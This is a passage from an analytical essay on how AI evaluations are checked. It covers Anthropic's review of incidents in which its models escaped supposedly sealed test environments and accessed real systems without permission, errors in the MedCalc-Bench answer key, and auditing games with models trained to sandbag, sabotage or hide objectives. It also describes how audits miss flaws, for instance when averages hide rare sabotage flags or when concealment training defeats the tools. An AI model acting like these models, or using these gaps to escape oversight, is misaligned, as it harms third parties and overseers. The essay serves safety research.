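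Outsiders also have some records. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, reports that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents identified the package Mythos 5 had uploaded to PyPI. The member posted about it on 6 September and thought he had first written it up about a month earlier. This kind of check covers only what a model does in public, so it would not have uncovered the January incident, in which the model entered a private machine.

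### Assumptions that Anthropic and Irregular shared

Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test environments had no internet connection, so neither had much reason to look for traffic leaving them. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two firms and said that neither had known of it. Anthropic's prompt also told the models that they had no internet access, and some of them used this to explain away evidence that they were online.

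Anthropic had no other check to catch the mistake. It conceded in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It had monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them live, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

Irregular also took part in the July review. This made practical sense because the firm had built the environments and knew best how they worked. But it had shared Anthropic's mistaken belief about them, and it had an interest in how the review described the failure. Irregular was also conducting its own investigation, which may find things the joint review missed, though this too is the work of a party to the events.

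All four incidents happened in environments that Irregular had built, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the supply chain for AI tests rather than four separate model failures. The outlet had earlier reported breaches at three AI companies that used the same vendor. Developers that buy their tests from one firm can all inherit the same fault, and their failure to notice it is poor evidence that it isn't there.

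Because the four incidents have a common origin, rediscovering them is also weaker evidence that the wider search works. They resemble one another more than incidents from four different vendors would, so a scan that finds one is likely to find the rest. The scan might do worse on a break-in from a very different kind of test.

Anthropic now asks outside partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. In prompts, partners are asked to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if a configuration mistake gives the model access.

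### From operational failure to misalignment

The supply-chain explanation accounts for how the models got online but not for what they did next, and Anthropic changed its mind about the latter.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, because Anthropic had told them they were offline. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent, had stopped once it recognised a real company. It cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

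By 31 August Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September it named the alignment problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on Claude's own statements.

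The facts of the three incidents had hardly changed in those six weeks, but Anthropic had tested the conclusions drawn from the transcripts about what the models believed, without taking the models' reasoning at face value.

In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about its situation during the run kept it from doing so. The research model showed a smaller gap for the evidence it had gathered while deciding whether the internet was real, with 66 per cent for the fresh copies against 31 per cent in the original run.

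Researchers used resampling to test what would have changed the models' behaviour. They returned to a chosen point in a transcript, changed what the model saw there, and had it continue from that point many times. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought everything was simulated, stronger signs of reality should have made it stop. When researchers added such signs just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent.

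This is the most damaging result for the July diagnosis. However, when researchers added a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief therefore made some difference, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task had a similar, short-lived effect. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

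By contrast, a false belief that the target was simulated explains very little of Opus 4.7's behaviour. When researchers interrupted its run to question it, it described the target as a real company in 89 per cent of answers and claimed permission to access the system in 75 per cent. Asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which it accessed the real site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining access involved only reading.

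Resampling also cast doubt on the most reassuring part of the July account. When researchers replayed the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It might have stopped later in some of the other runs, but Anthropic isn't sure. Anthropic had drawn encouragement from a single transcript, and the model's good behaviour in it may have been luck.

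Checks on the models' internal activity added less. One tool turns this activity into a short plain-language description. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, the description gave some sign that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. Another tool measures how closely the internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. It found slightly more traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" than in comparable passages. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own, because the first tool's descriptions can include made-up details and the second tool only scores single words. When the first tool described a model as "building a justification for continuing", the description might only have summarised an argument that the model was writing at the time.

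The revised diagnosis therefore depends mainly on resampling and on showing the evidence out of context. Both have weaknesses. Researchers resample from the middle of a run, so a model may continue bad behaviour only because it appears earlier in the transcript. Language models graded most of the outputs. Anthropic's staff designed these graders and read the outputs the graders flagged, but couldn't check everything. The staff have more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. The result about Mythos 5's indifference to signs of reality is a comparison, so it deserves more confidence than the figure of 5.5 per cent.

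Although the models' written reasoning misled Anthropic in July, the company says it still trusts that reasoning and the models' answers to questions more than resampling or the internal tools, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those two kinds of evidence.

Anthropic still accepts the part of the old diagnosis that says none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But a diagnosis affects what a company tries to fix, and a purely operational one would have given Anthropic little reason to look at how it had trained Mythos 5.

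When Anthropic did look, it found a decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits and accept failure. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees also found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, researchers scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The median was 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 2 for a version with more of these exercises.

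Anthropic's review of its training also shows how a verification step can discard correct findings. The company reports that automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and the environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic suspects that flaws like these contributed to the incidents.

Anthropic reached its harsher conclusion about itself without institutional independence, by using better methods on transcripts it already had. That counts in favour of careful self-examination but doesn't show that it is enough, because the company knew METR was going to investigate the same incidents. Nobody can say how far it would have taken the examination otherwise.

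### METR's investigation

Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the models involved. Two days earlier, METR had published its views on what questions such an investigation should answer, what access it might need and how investigators should share the findings.

Anthropic and METR had signed an agreement by 9 September. As Anthropic describes it, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic doesn't say in its description whether it may redact or block METR's report.

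METR's access to other transcripts matters because of how the January incident came to light. If METR could see only what Anthropic had already identified as relevant, it would miss anything Anthropic's searches had missed. With wider access, it can look for incidents itself, although it still depends on Anthropic's records being complete. METR will also examine the January incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely than the other three because, it says, it found the incident late and an early version of an older model was involved. METR would therefore be producing the first thorough analysis of that incident rather than checking an existing one.

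In October Anthropic and METR began a broader arrangement, announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms don't necessarily apply to the September agreement.

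An eight-week term that began when Anthropic announced the agreement would have ended in early November. As of 23 November, METR's list of its publications contained no report on the four incidents. It did include a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the risk report. METR may have extended the investigation or may still be writing it up. Until it publishes, the claim that there were only four incidents of this severity rests on Anthropic's own search.

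## A medical benchmark whose answers were checked and then recomputed

Developers and auditors can share a mistaken answer key, just as Anthropic and Irregular shared a mistaken belief about a test environment. Many tests of AI models are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a recorded answer to each. An auditor checking a developer's score will usually run the same questions and mark the model's responses against the same recorded answers. If some of those recorded answers are wrong, the two scores can match and both be wrong, even if the auditor has no ties to the developer.

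*Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined the answer key of *MedCalc-Bench*, a widely used benchmark that appeared in 2024. The benchmark tests whether a model can read a patient's case notes and work out a standard medical score, such as stroke risk. It covers 55 calculations and has 1,047 test items. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5 per cent of the recorded one.

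The benchmark's creators produced the recorded answers by having GPT-4 extract the relevant values from each note, then using programs they had written to combine those values into a score. They describe the test items as manually reviewed, but Ye and colleagues point out that the creators did not report how often the reviewers disagreed with GPT-4.

In January 2026 Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores of 47.9 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 54.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did not say which version of the benchmark it had used. The benchmark's creators had released a revised version two months earlier, so Ye and colleagues ran both models on both versions. Haiku scored 50.7 per cent on the original and 65.3 per cent on the revised version, while Sonnet scored 62.6 and 80.5 per cent. Ye and colleagues infer that Anthropic had probably used the original.

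An outsider who reran only the original benchmark would have confirmed the Haiku score to within three points but learned nothing about whether the answer key was right. The revised version also replaced some of the notes and has 1,100 test items, so the corrected answers may not explain the whole difference, but a gap of 15 to 18 points is large. The errors in the original key made the models look less capable than they were, which would make a model look safer on a test of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

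### Reviewing the recorded answers

In phase 1, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each note and question, along with the recorded answer, the values GPT-4 had extracted and a description of the formula. They instructed Gemini, which could search the web, to check whether the recorded answer was correct and to flag only errors that mattered clinically. Gemini reviewed every item five times, and an item counted as a likely error only if at least four runs flagged it.

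This voting rule makes an objection more trustworthy but lets more errors through. Suppose each run objects to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, and the runs err independently. Requiring four objections out of five cuts the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about 0.05 per cent but lowers the catch rate from 80 to 74 per cent. Real runs of a single model are not that independent, so voting removes Gemini's occasional mistakes but not the ones it makes every time.

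The review flagged 279 answers, or 26.6 per cent, from 40 of the 55 calculations. Some of the errors are obvious from the derivation. For one patient, whose note gave no albumin level, GPT-4 had entered the level of haemoglobin, a different protein. The program calculated correctly from the wrong input and returned a meaningless −2.75. Another item applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low. In a third, the program for a coma scale added one value twice.

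A physician then chose seven flagged items from his own specialty, read Gemini's criticisms and agreed with all of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he picked the items himself and saw the criticisms while judging them. The check also did not cover the 768 answers that passed.

### Recomputing the answers

In Phase 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro received only the note and the question, and could search the web and run Python code. It had to work out the answer or conclude that the question had none. Each item again had five runs, and a result became the new answer if at least four agreed on it.

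Gemini produced a new answer for 887 items. On the other 160, its answers varied too much between runs, so the researchers left those items without a new answer. They suspect that these are the hardest items, where a physician's help may matter most.

In 220 of the 887 cases, the new answer differed from the recorded one by more than the permitted margin. In another 66, Gemini labelled the score impossible to calculate properly from the note. The recomputation cast doubt on 286 recorded answers, or 32.2 per cent of the 887 and 27.3 per cent of the full test set. If all 286 are wrong, a model that never made a mistake would score at most 73 per cent on the original benchmark.

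The review had questioned 279 answers, a similar number. Ye and colleagues compare only the totals, which could be this close even if the two phases had questioned entirely different items. Two lists of this length drawn at random from 1,047 items would have about 76 items in common. Depending on the overlap, the phases together questioned between 286 and 565 answers. The researchers have released most of their raw results, so somebody could count the overlap. This would be worth doing, because a physician could then examine the items that only one phase questioned and perhaps find where the other phase goes wrong.

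### What the physicians checked

Three physicians, from paediatrics, anaesthesiology and oncology, recomputed 50 of the 286 disputed answers by hand. They saw only the note and the question, and could declare a question unanswerable. Their answers matched the new ones in 37 cases and the old ones in 10. When both answers being compared were numbers, the old answers differed from the physicians' by an average of 72.7 per cent and the new ones by 20.1 per cent.

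This is the best evidence in the study that the new answers are better, since neither set of answers could influence the physicians. But only one physician answered each item, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. At least three of the physicians' answers matched neither the old answer nor the new one. All three physicians worked in the same healthcare system. Doctors from the same three fields as the physicians co-wrote the study, so the physicians may also have been members of the team.

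The researchers chose the 50 items from a list sorted by the size of the disagreement, largest first, so the old answers probably do better on the other disputed items. Ye and colleagues nevertheless treat the 50 as typical when they estimate the average error over the whole test set. They assume that the old answers are perfect wherever phase 2 raised no objection, and still get an error of about 20 per cent for the old answers and at most 9 per cent for the new. That assumption favours the old answers, but the calculation also treats the old and new answers as nearly equal on all 761 undisputed items, 160 of which have no new answer.

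No physician recomputed any of the 601 items on which the old and new answers agreed. If GPT-4 and Gemini misread a note in the same way, the resulting error is among these items, so the models' agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right. If the physicians had recomputed a random 50 of these items and found no errors, the rule of three would have put the share of wrong answers among all 601 at no more than about 6 per cent, or 36 items. But Ye and colleagues wanted to repair the key, and the disputed items were a better use of the physicians' limited time for that.

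### Judging an answer and producing one

A reviewer who sees how someone reached an answer can point to the exact mistake, as Gemini did with the haemoglobin. But seeing the derivation also affects what the reviewer notices. Many of the notes follow a patient over weeks, and the question often doesn't specify which day to score. A reviewer may accept the day used in the answer key because it looks reasonable, while someone who starts from the note may choose another. Recomputation reveals such choices only as a difference between two numbers, without showing which number is wrong or whether both are defensible.

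*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that when reasoning models reviewed a solution with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, they frequently solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then approved the faulty steps or made up a justification for them. This behaviour disappeared when the answer was wrong. The exact frequencies are uncertain, because another model classified the reviews and it agreed with people on only 74 of 100. A model that reviews this way could approve a faulty formula whenever it happened to give the right result for the patient in question.

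Hiding the answer prevents this, but a model can still repeat its mistake. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. When the same model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it reproduced a compatible error 79 per cent of the time. In a stricter comparison of 1,498 wrong answers, solving the question again corrected 120, or 8 per cent. The model had trouble with the image itself and was not just deferring to an answer it could see.

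Blind recomputation had a better chance of catching errors in the MedCalc-Bench study because Gemini was checking another model's work. GPT-4 had extracted the values without writing out any reasoning or looking anything up, while Gemini could reason, search and run code. The two models also come from different developers, which probably helps, since *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family. But phase 2 is still not a strong check on phase 1, because Gemini did the work in both, and an error it makes consistently could appear in each.

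*Verification Mirage* also describes a way to use a disagreement between two answers. The answers are used only to find the smallest visual detail on which they differ, and a fresh observer then examines that detail without seeing either answer. Something similar might work for MedCalc-Bench. A physician reading the note fresh could say in a minute what albumin level it gives, if any, which is much easier to settle than whether −2.75 is correct.

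### Shared formulas and guidelines

The benchmark took its 55 calculations from MDCalc, a website that 65 per cent of US physicians use, and Ye and colleagues treat the site's formulas as a de facto standard. A physician working alone therefore still depends on a formula that somebody else chose. If an MDCalc formula is out of date, a model that searches the web and a physician who relies on the site may both use it and get the same answer.

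Some questions have no single right formula. Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to equivalent amounts of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied a daily methadone dose above 60 milligrams by 12, while the current guidance multiplies it by 4.7. A patient on 100 milligrams a day is therefore taking the equivalent of either 1,200 or 470 milligrams of morphine, and some states still follow the older schedule. Another kind of problem appeared in an item that asked for the fluid needs of a 1.1-kilogram cat using a rule meant for humans. Ye and colleagues recommend that the benchmark record the guideline and the point in time for each question, and allow a model to decline.

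*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) instead compared the 55 programs with the clinical sources for each formula and found more than 20 errors. In the program for a common index of chronic illness, "liver disease" was misspelled, so every patient with liver disease lost the points for it. A person can find this error by reading the program, but recomputing the answers would miss it if all the patients checked had healthy livers. Reading the programs cannot reveal that GPT-4 misread a note.

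His audit has its own dependencies. He counts replacing one liver score with its newer version as a correction, though this reflects a choice of guideline as much as it fixes a mistake. He also gave GPT-5.2 the 198 items that a weaker model had failed on the revised benchmark, and GPT-5.2 got 58 of them wrong. He attributed 19 of these failures to the answer key or the scoring and ten to ambiguous questions. But he relied partly on GPT-5.2's assessment of its own answers, so the tested model's own output influenced his judgment of whether the key was wrong.

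### When developers train on the same key

A faulty answer key can also change models, because developers use benchmark answers to reward them during training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 practice items. They rewarded one copy for matching the old answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the 887 test items with new answers, the copy trained on the old answers scored 62.6 per cent and the copy trained on the new answers scored 71.4 per cent.

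The comparison favours the second copy, because Gemini produced its training answers and the test answers in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment shows that the choice of answer key affects what a model learns, but doesn't establish that the new key is accurate. The evidence for its accuracy comes mostly from the 50 items the physicians recomputed.

The original practice and test answers came from the same extraction method and programs, so a model trained on the practice items can learn the programs' mistakes. An auditor who then uses the original test items will mark those mistakes as correct and confirm the developer's score.

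## Tests of auditors on models with planted flaws

Researchers who test auditors avoid much of the trouble with answer keys by planting the flaws themselves. One team, often called the red team, trains a model to behave badly in a particular way and usually to hide it. Other people or AI agents then audit the model without knowing what the red team did. The red team knows the answer, so it can mark the auditors' reports and calculate their catch rate, which is the share of planted flaws they identify. If some models have no planted flaw, the test also measures false alarms.

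### Four teams and one hidden objective

Much of the later work builds on Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The planted flaw concerned reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's responses during training. The red team invented 52 possible reward-model errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

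The model also exploited the other five. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the model's belief that reward models scored them highly, so the red team concluded that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The red team also trained it never to reveal this objective.

Four teams investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, Anthropic told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams correctly identified errors in reward models as the cause and listed the 52 behaviours.

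All three successful teams had a sample of the training data and found the small part that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors there or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, and one of the features that became active led them to the training documents that revealed the flaw. Searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence turned out to work equally well, although Anthropic had at first thought that the tool had extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

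The tool did have an advantage over searching the data in another case, where the model wrote a chocolate omelette recipe. A search for the recipe finds only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote it were about reward-model errors.

The test is better evidence for the value of access than for the value of any technique. Anthropic points out that a real flaw may have no small set of documents that explains it, so even the finding about access may not fully apply to real flaws.

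Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They tried two techniques that don't require access to a model's internals: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue a third-person description of "the assistant". On the original model, these had revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of attempts respectively, but on the Llama model they almost never did. Since the objective was the same, the difference must come from the underlying model or from how the researchers trained it.

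### Innocent models and false alarms

The March 2025 test used only one model, which had a planted flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that also included models without the flaw auditors were looking for. That flaw was sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities. Two of the five models performed below their ability on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the red team had added to attract suspicion.

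The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

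The auditors' most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test. This restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

Taylor and colleagues decline to calculate error rates from these results because they had one team of auditors and only ten models, including five from a practice round. But it would be badly misleading to report that the auditors caught half of the sandbagging models in the first phase without also reporting the false accusations.

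### Auditing agents

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, whereas AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented three such agents.

Anthropic tested the first agent, which investigates a model in depth, on the game that the four human teams had played. A single run succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and runs often failed because the agent stuck to an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

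The gain is smaller than it looks. Four independent runs would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time, and ten would do so 75 per cent of the time. Runs of the same agent probably settle on some of the same wrong hypotheses, and whatever combines their findings must also pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Even 42 per cent may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used this game while developing it.

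The second agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. The test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent has hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning, without knowing what to expect. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing a large number of suspicious transcripts for a person to review, so it is a screening pass. Its catch rate is uncertain, because the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. A reader who commented on the post was troubled that the missed behaviours included deliberately poor work on research and writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. The reader thought these were more dangerous than most.

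### How Petri screens a model

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates this kind of broad search. A researcher writes seed instructions, each describing a situation to try, such as the model being tested working in a fictional company and coming across evidence of wrongdoing. For each seed, an auditor model plans and simulates the situation. It plays the users, invents software tools and makes up their results, and it can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and researchers read the transcripts that look worst.

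Petri's first release included results for 14 models on 111 seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and said it did this so that people would see the results as neutral. The tool is now more independent, but audits that use it may not be, because a developer can still choose the seeds and which transcripts to read.

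Google DeepMind has a similar tool, *Gram* (2026). Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs across 17 simulated situations that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. Many of these cases came from overeagerness, with the model playing a role or pursuing its task too zealously. A flag alone doesn't show whether the model was overeager or intended harm.

Petri can miss a flaw before the judge reads anything, because the seeds may not include a situation that brings the flaw out, or the model may overlook an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic noticed the second problem after it made the scenarios more realistic, partly to reduce evaluation awareness. Opportunities now came later in the conversation and among more mundane material. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggested that some had not noticed the opportunities, so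 the better scores are not evidence of restraint.

Researchers know less about the judge's own errors. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three models from different developers judge the same automated audits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the judges' agreement was 0.63 on compliance with harmful requests, 0.69 on cheating to earn a reward and 0.75 on sycophancy. Two of the judges produced transcript rankings that were much closer to each other than to the third judge's. These figures measure how consistent the judges were with one another and don't show whether their judgments were correct.

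*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compared judges with a person, who read 30 transcripts without seeing the judges' verdicts. One judge, which looked for models that edited files while answering a question, agreed with the person on only seven of ten transcripts. The paper attributes the disagreements to the person, who ignored edits that seemed immaterial even though the written instructions counted them. That may be right, but it shows that human checks need checking too. As the paper acknowledges, ten transcripts per judge are enough to reveal a badly broken judge but too few to estimate an error rate.

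*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative test so far, which covered the whole audit process. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide from auditors. Anthropic's internal version of Petri tested these three and two versions not trained to sabotage, with about 700 seeds and 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

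He got all five right. Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The judge's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the flags disappeared when Petri condensed thousands of transcripts into averages and an overall report. The innocent versions also sometimes behaved erratically, which made them harder to tell apart from the sabotaging ones. Rare events barely change an average. If 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 0.9 for misbehaviour and the rest score 0.2, the average is 0.207, compared with 0.2 if there had been no sabotage.

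Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. But he knew he was looking for saboteurs, and an auditor of an ordinary model would not know that. These saboteurs were also blatant at least some of the time. If a model did only slightly worse work than it could, no single transcript might look suspicious, and auditors might have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents make such comparisons well.

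### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on many more flaws. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. They trained half of the models on chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

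The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text outside the chat format. A tool that let the agent write the openings itself brought no improvement, partly because the agent never used it in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

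How the researchers planted the flaw mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3 per cent on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2 per cent on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger kind. In the second group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered the agent's success rate. Tools that look inside the model helped on the easiest models and did slight harm on those with the stronger concealment training. A company that tested its auditors only on the easy group could therefore report a high success rate for methods that are of little or no use on the hard one.

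In an experiment directly relevant to staged audits, Sheshadri and colleagues first ran Petri on each model, then let the agent read summaries of the 50 transcripts that looked most important. With these summaries, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. The summaries helped with some flaws, such as excessive deference to users, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

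Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that had only chat. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as a drive for self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never considered. The second pass lost some of its independence of information, and its agents mostly investigated what the first pass had already covered. One remedy is to have the second agent investigate and write down its conclusions before it reads anything from the first.

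AuditBench does not measure how often auditors raise false alarms, because every model has a planted flaw and an agent with ten guesses can be wrong nine times and still succeed. Current agents would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model.

Some of the models may also show their planted flaws too weakly to be a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models that Sheshadri and colleagues had built on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find, so counting that as a miss could understate the auditor's ability. The main AuditBench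 results come from the larger Llama models, which all met the laxer standard of showing their planted behaviour more than the untrained model did.

The paper's own detection method worked on all seven models that passed. With so few models, its true miss rate could still be as high as 35 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence limit, by the same reasoning as the rule of three).

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

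An auditor can do well on planted flaws and still miss real ones. One reason is that the people who build auditing tools also choose which flaws to plant. In AuditBench the two sides also share a model family, because one Claude model wrote the demonstrations of bad behaviour and another searched for the resulting flaws. If planters and auditors overlook the same kind of flaw, nobody plants it and the catch rate is unaffected. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours resembles the recklessness behind the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records.

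Researchers can reply that auditing agents also find behaviours nobody planted. Anthropic's third agent found several in Claude 4 models, including a "spiritual bliss" state. This is evidence that the agents' abilities extend beyond planted flaws, but it doesn't establish a catch rate, because nobody knows how many other behaviours the agent missed. Using flaws chosen by outsiders or copied from real incidents would probably do more to answer the objection.

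Planting a flaw may also leave traces that a natural flaw wouldn't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of the originals, using only the first few words of random web pages. These pages had nothing to do with the special training, but the differences in activity still revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An agent that received this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model.

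The traces seem to come from training on a large amount of material about one subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated text, the traces mostly disappeared, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. Researchers can therefore make planted flaws harder to find. AuditBench had already done some of this, since half of the chat transcripts it used for training were ordinary conversations.

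*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a flaw affects detection. ("Model organism" is the researchers' term for a model with a planted behaviour.) The researchers planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied greatly between methods. Working the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Passing the quirk to a fresh model, by training it on the outputs of a model that already had the quirk, usually hid it far better still.

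That suggests existing tests overstate how well auditors find flaws. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Crude training can damage a model so badly that the auditor's tools stop working. One released model had learned to answer only yes or no, so it didn't explain a decision when an auditor asked it to. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of Szablewski's models. The better a model had kept its general knowledge and ability to converse, the more easily one common tool could read the quirk from its internal activity.

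The two findings are compatible, because one concerns how the flaw entered the model and the other how much of the model survived. Together they mean that simply lowering a catch rate does not correct for the artificiality of planted flaws. Taylor and colleagues are similarly unsure about sandbagging. A model deliberately trained to underperform may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident, because it doesn't need to write out any reasoning about underperforming. But further training may expose the underperformance more easily in the deliberately trained model.

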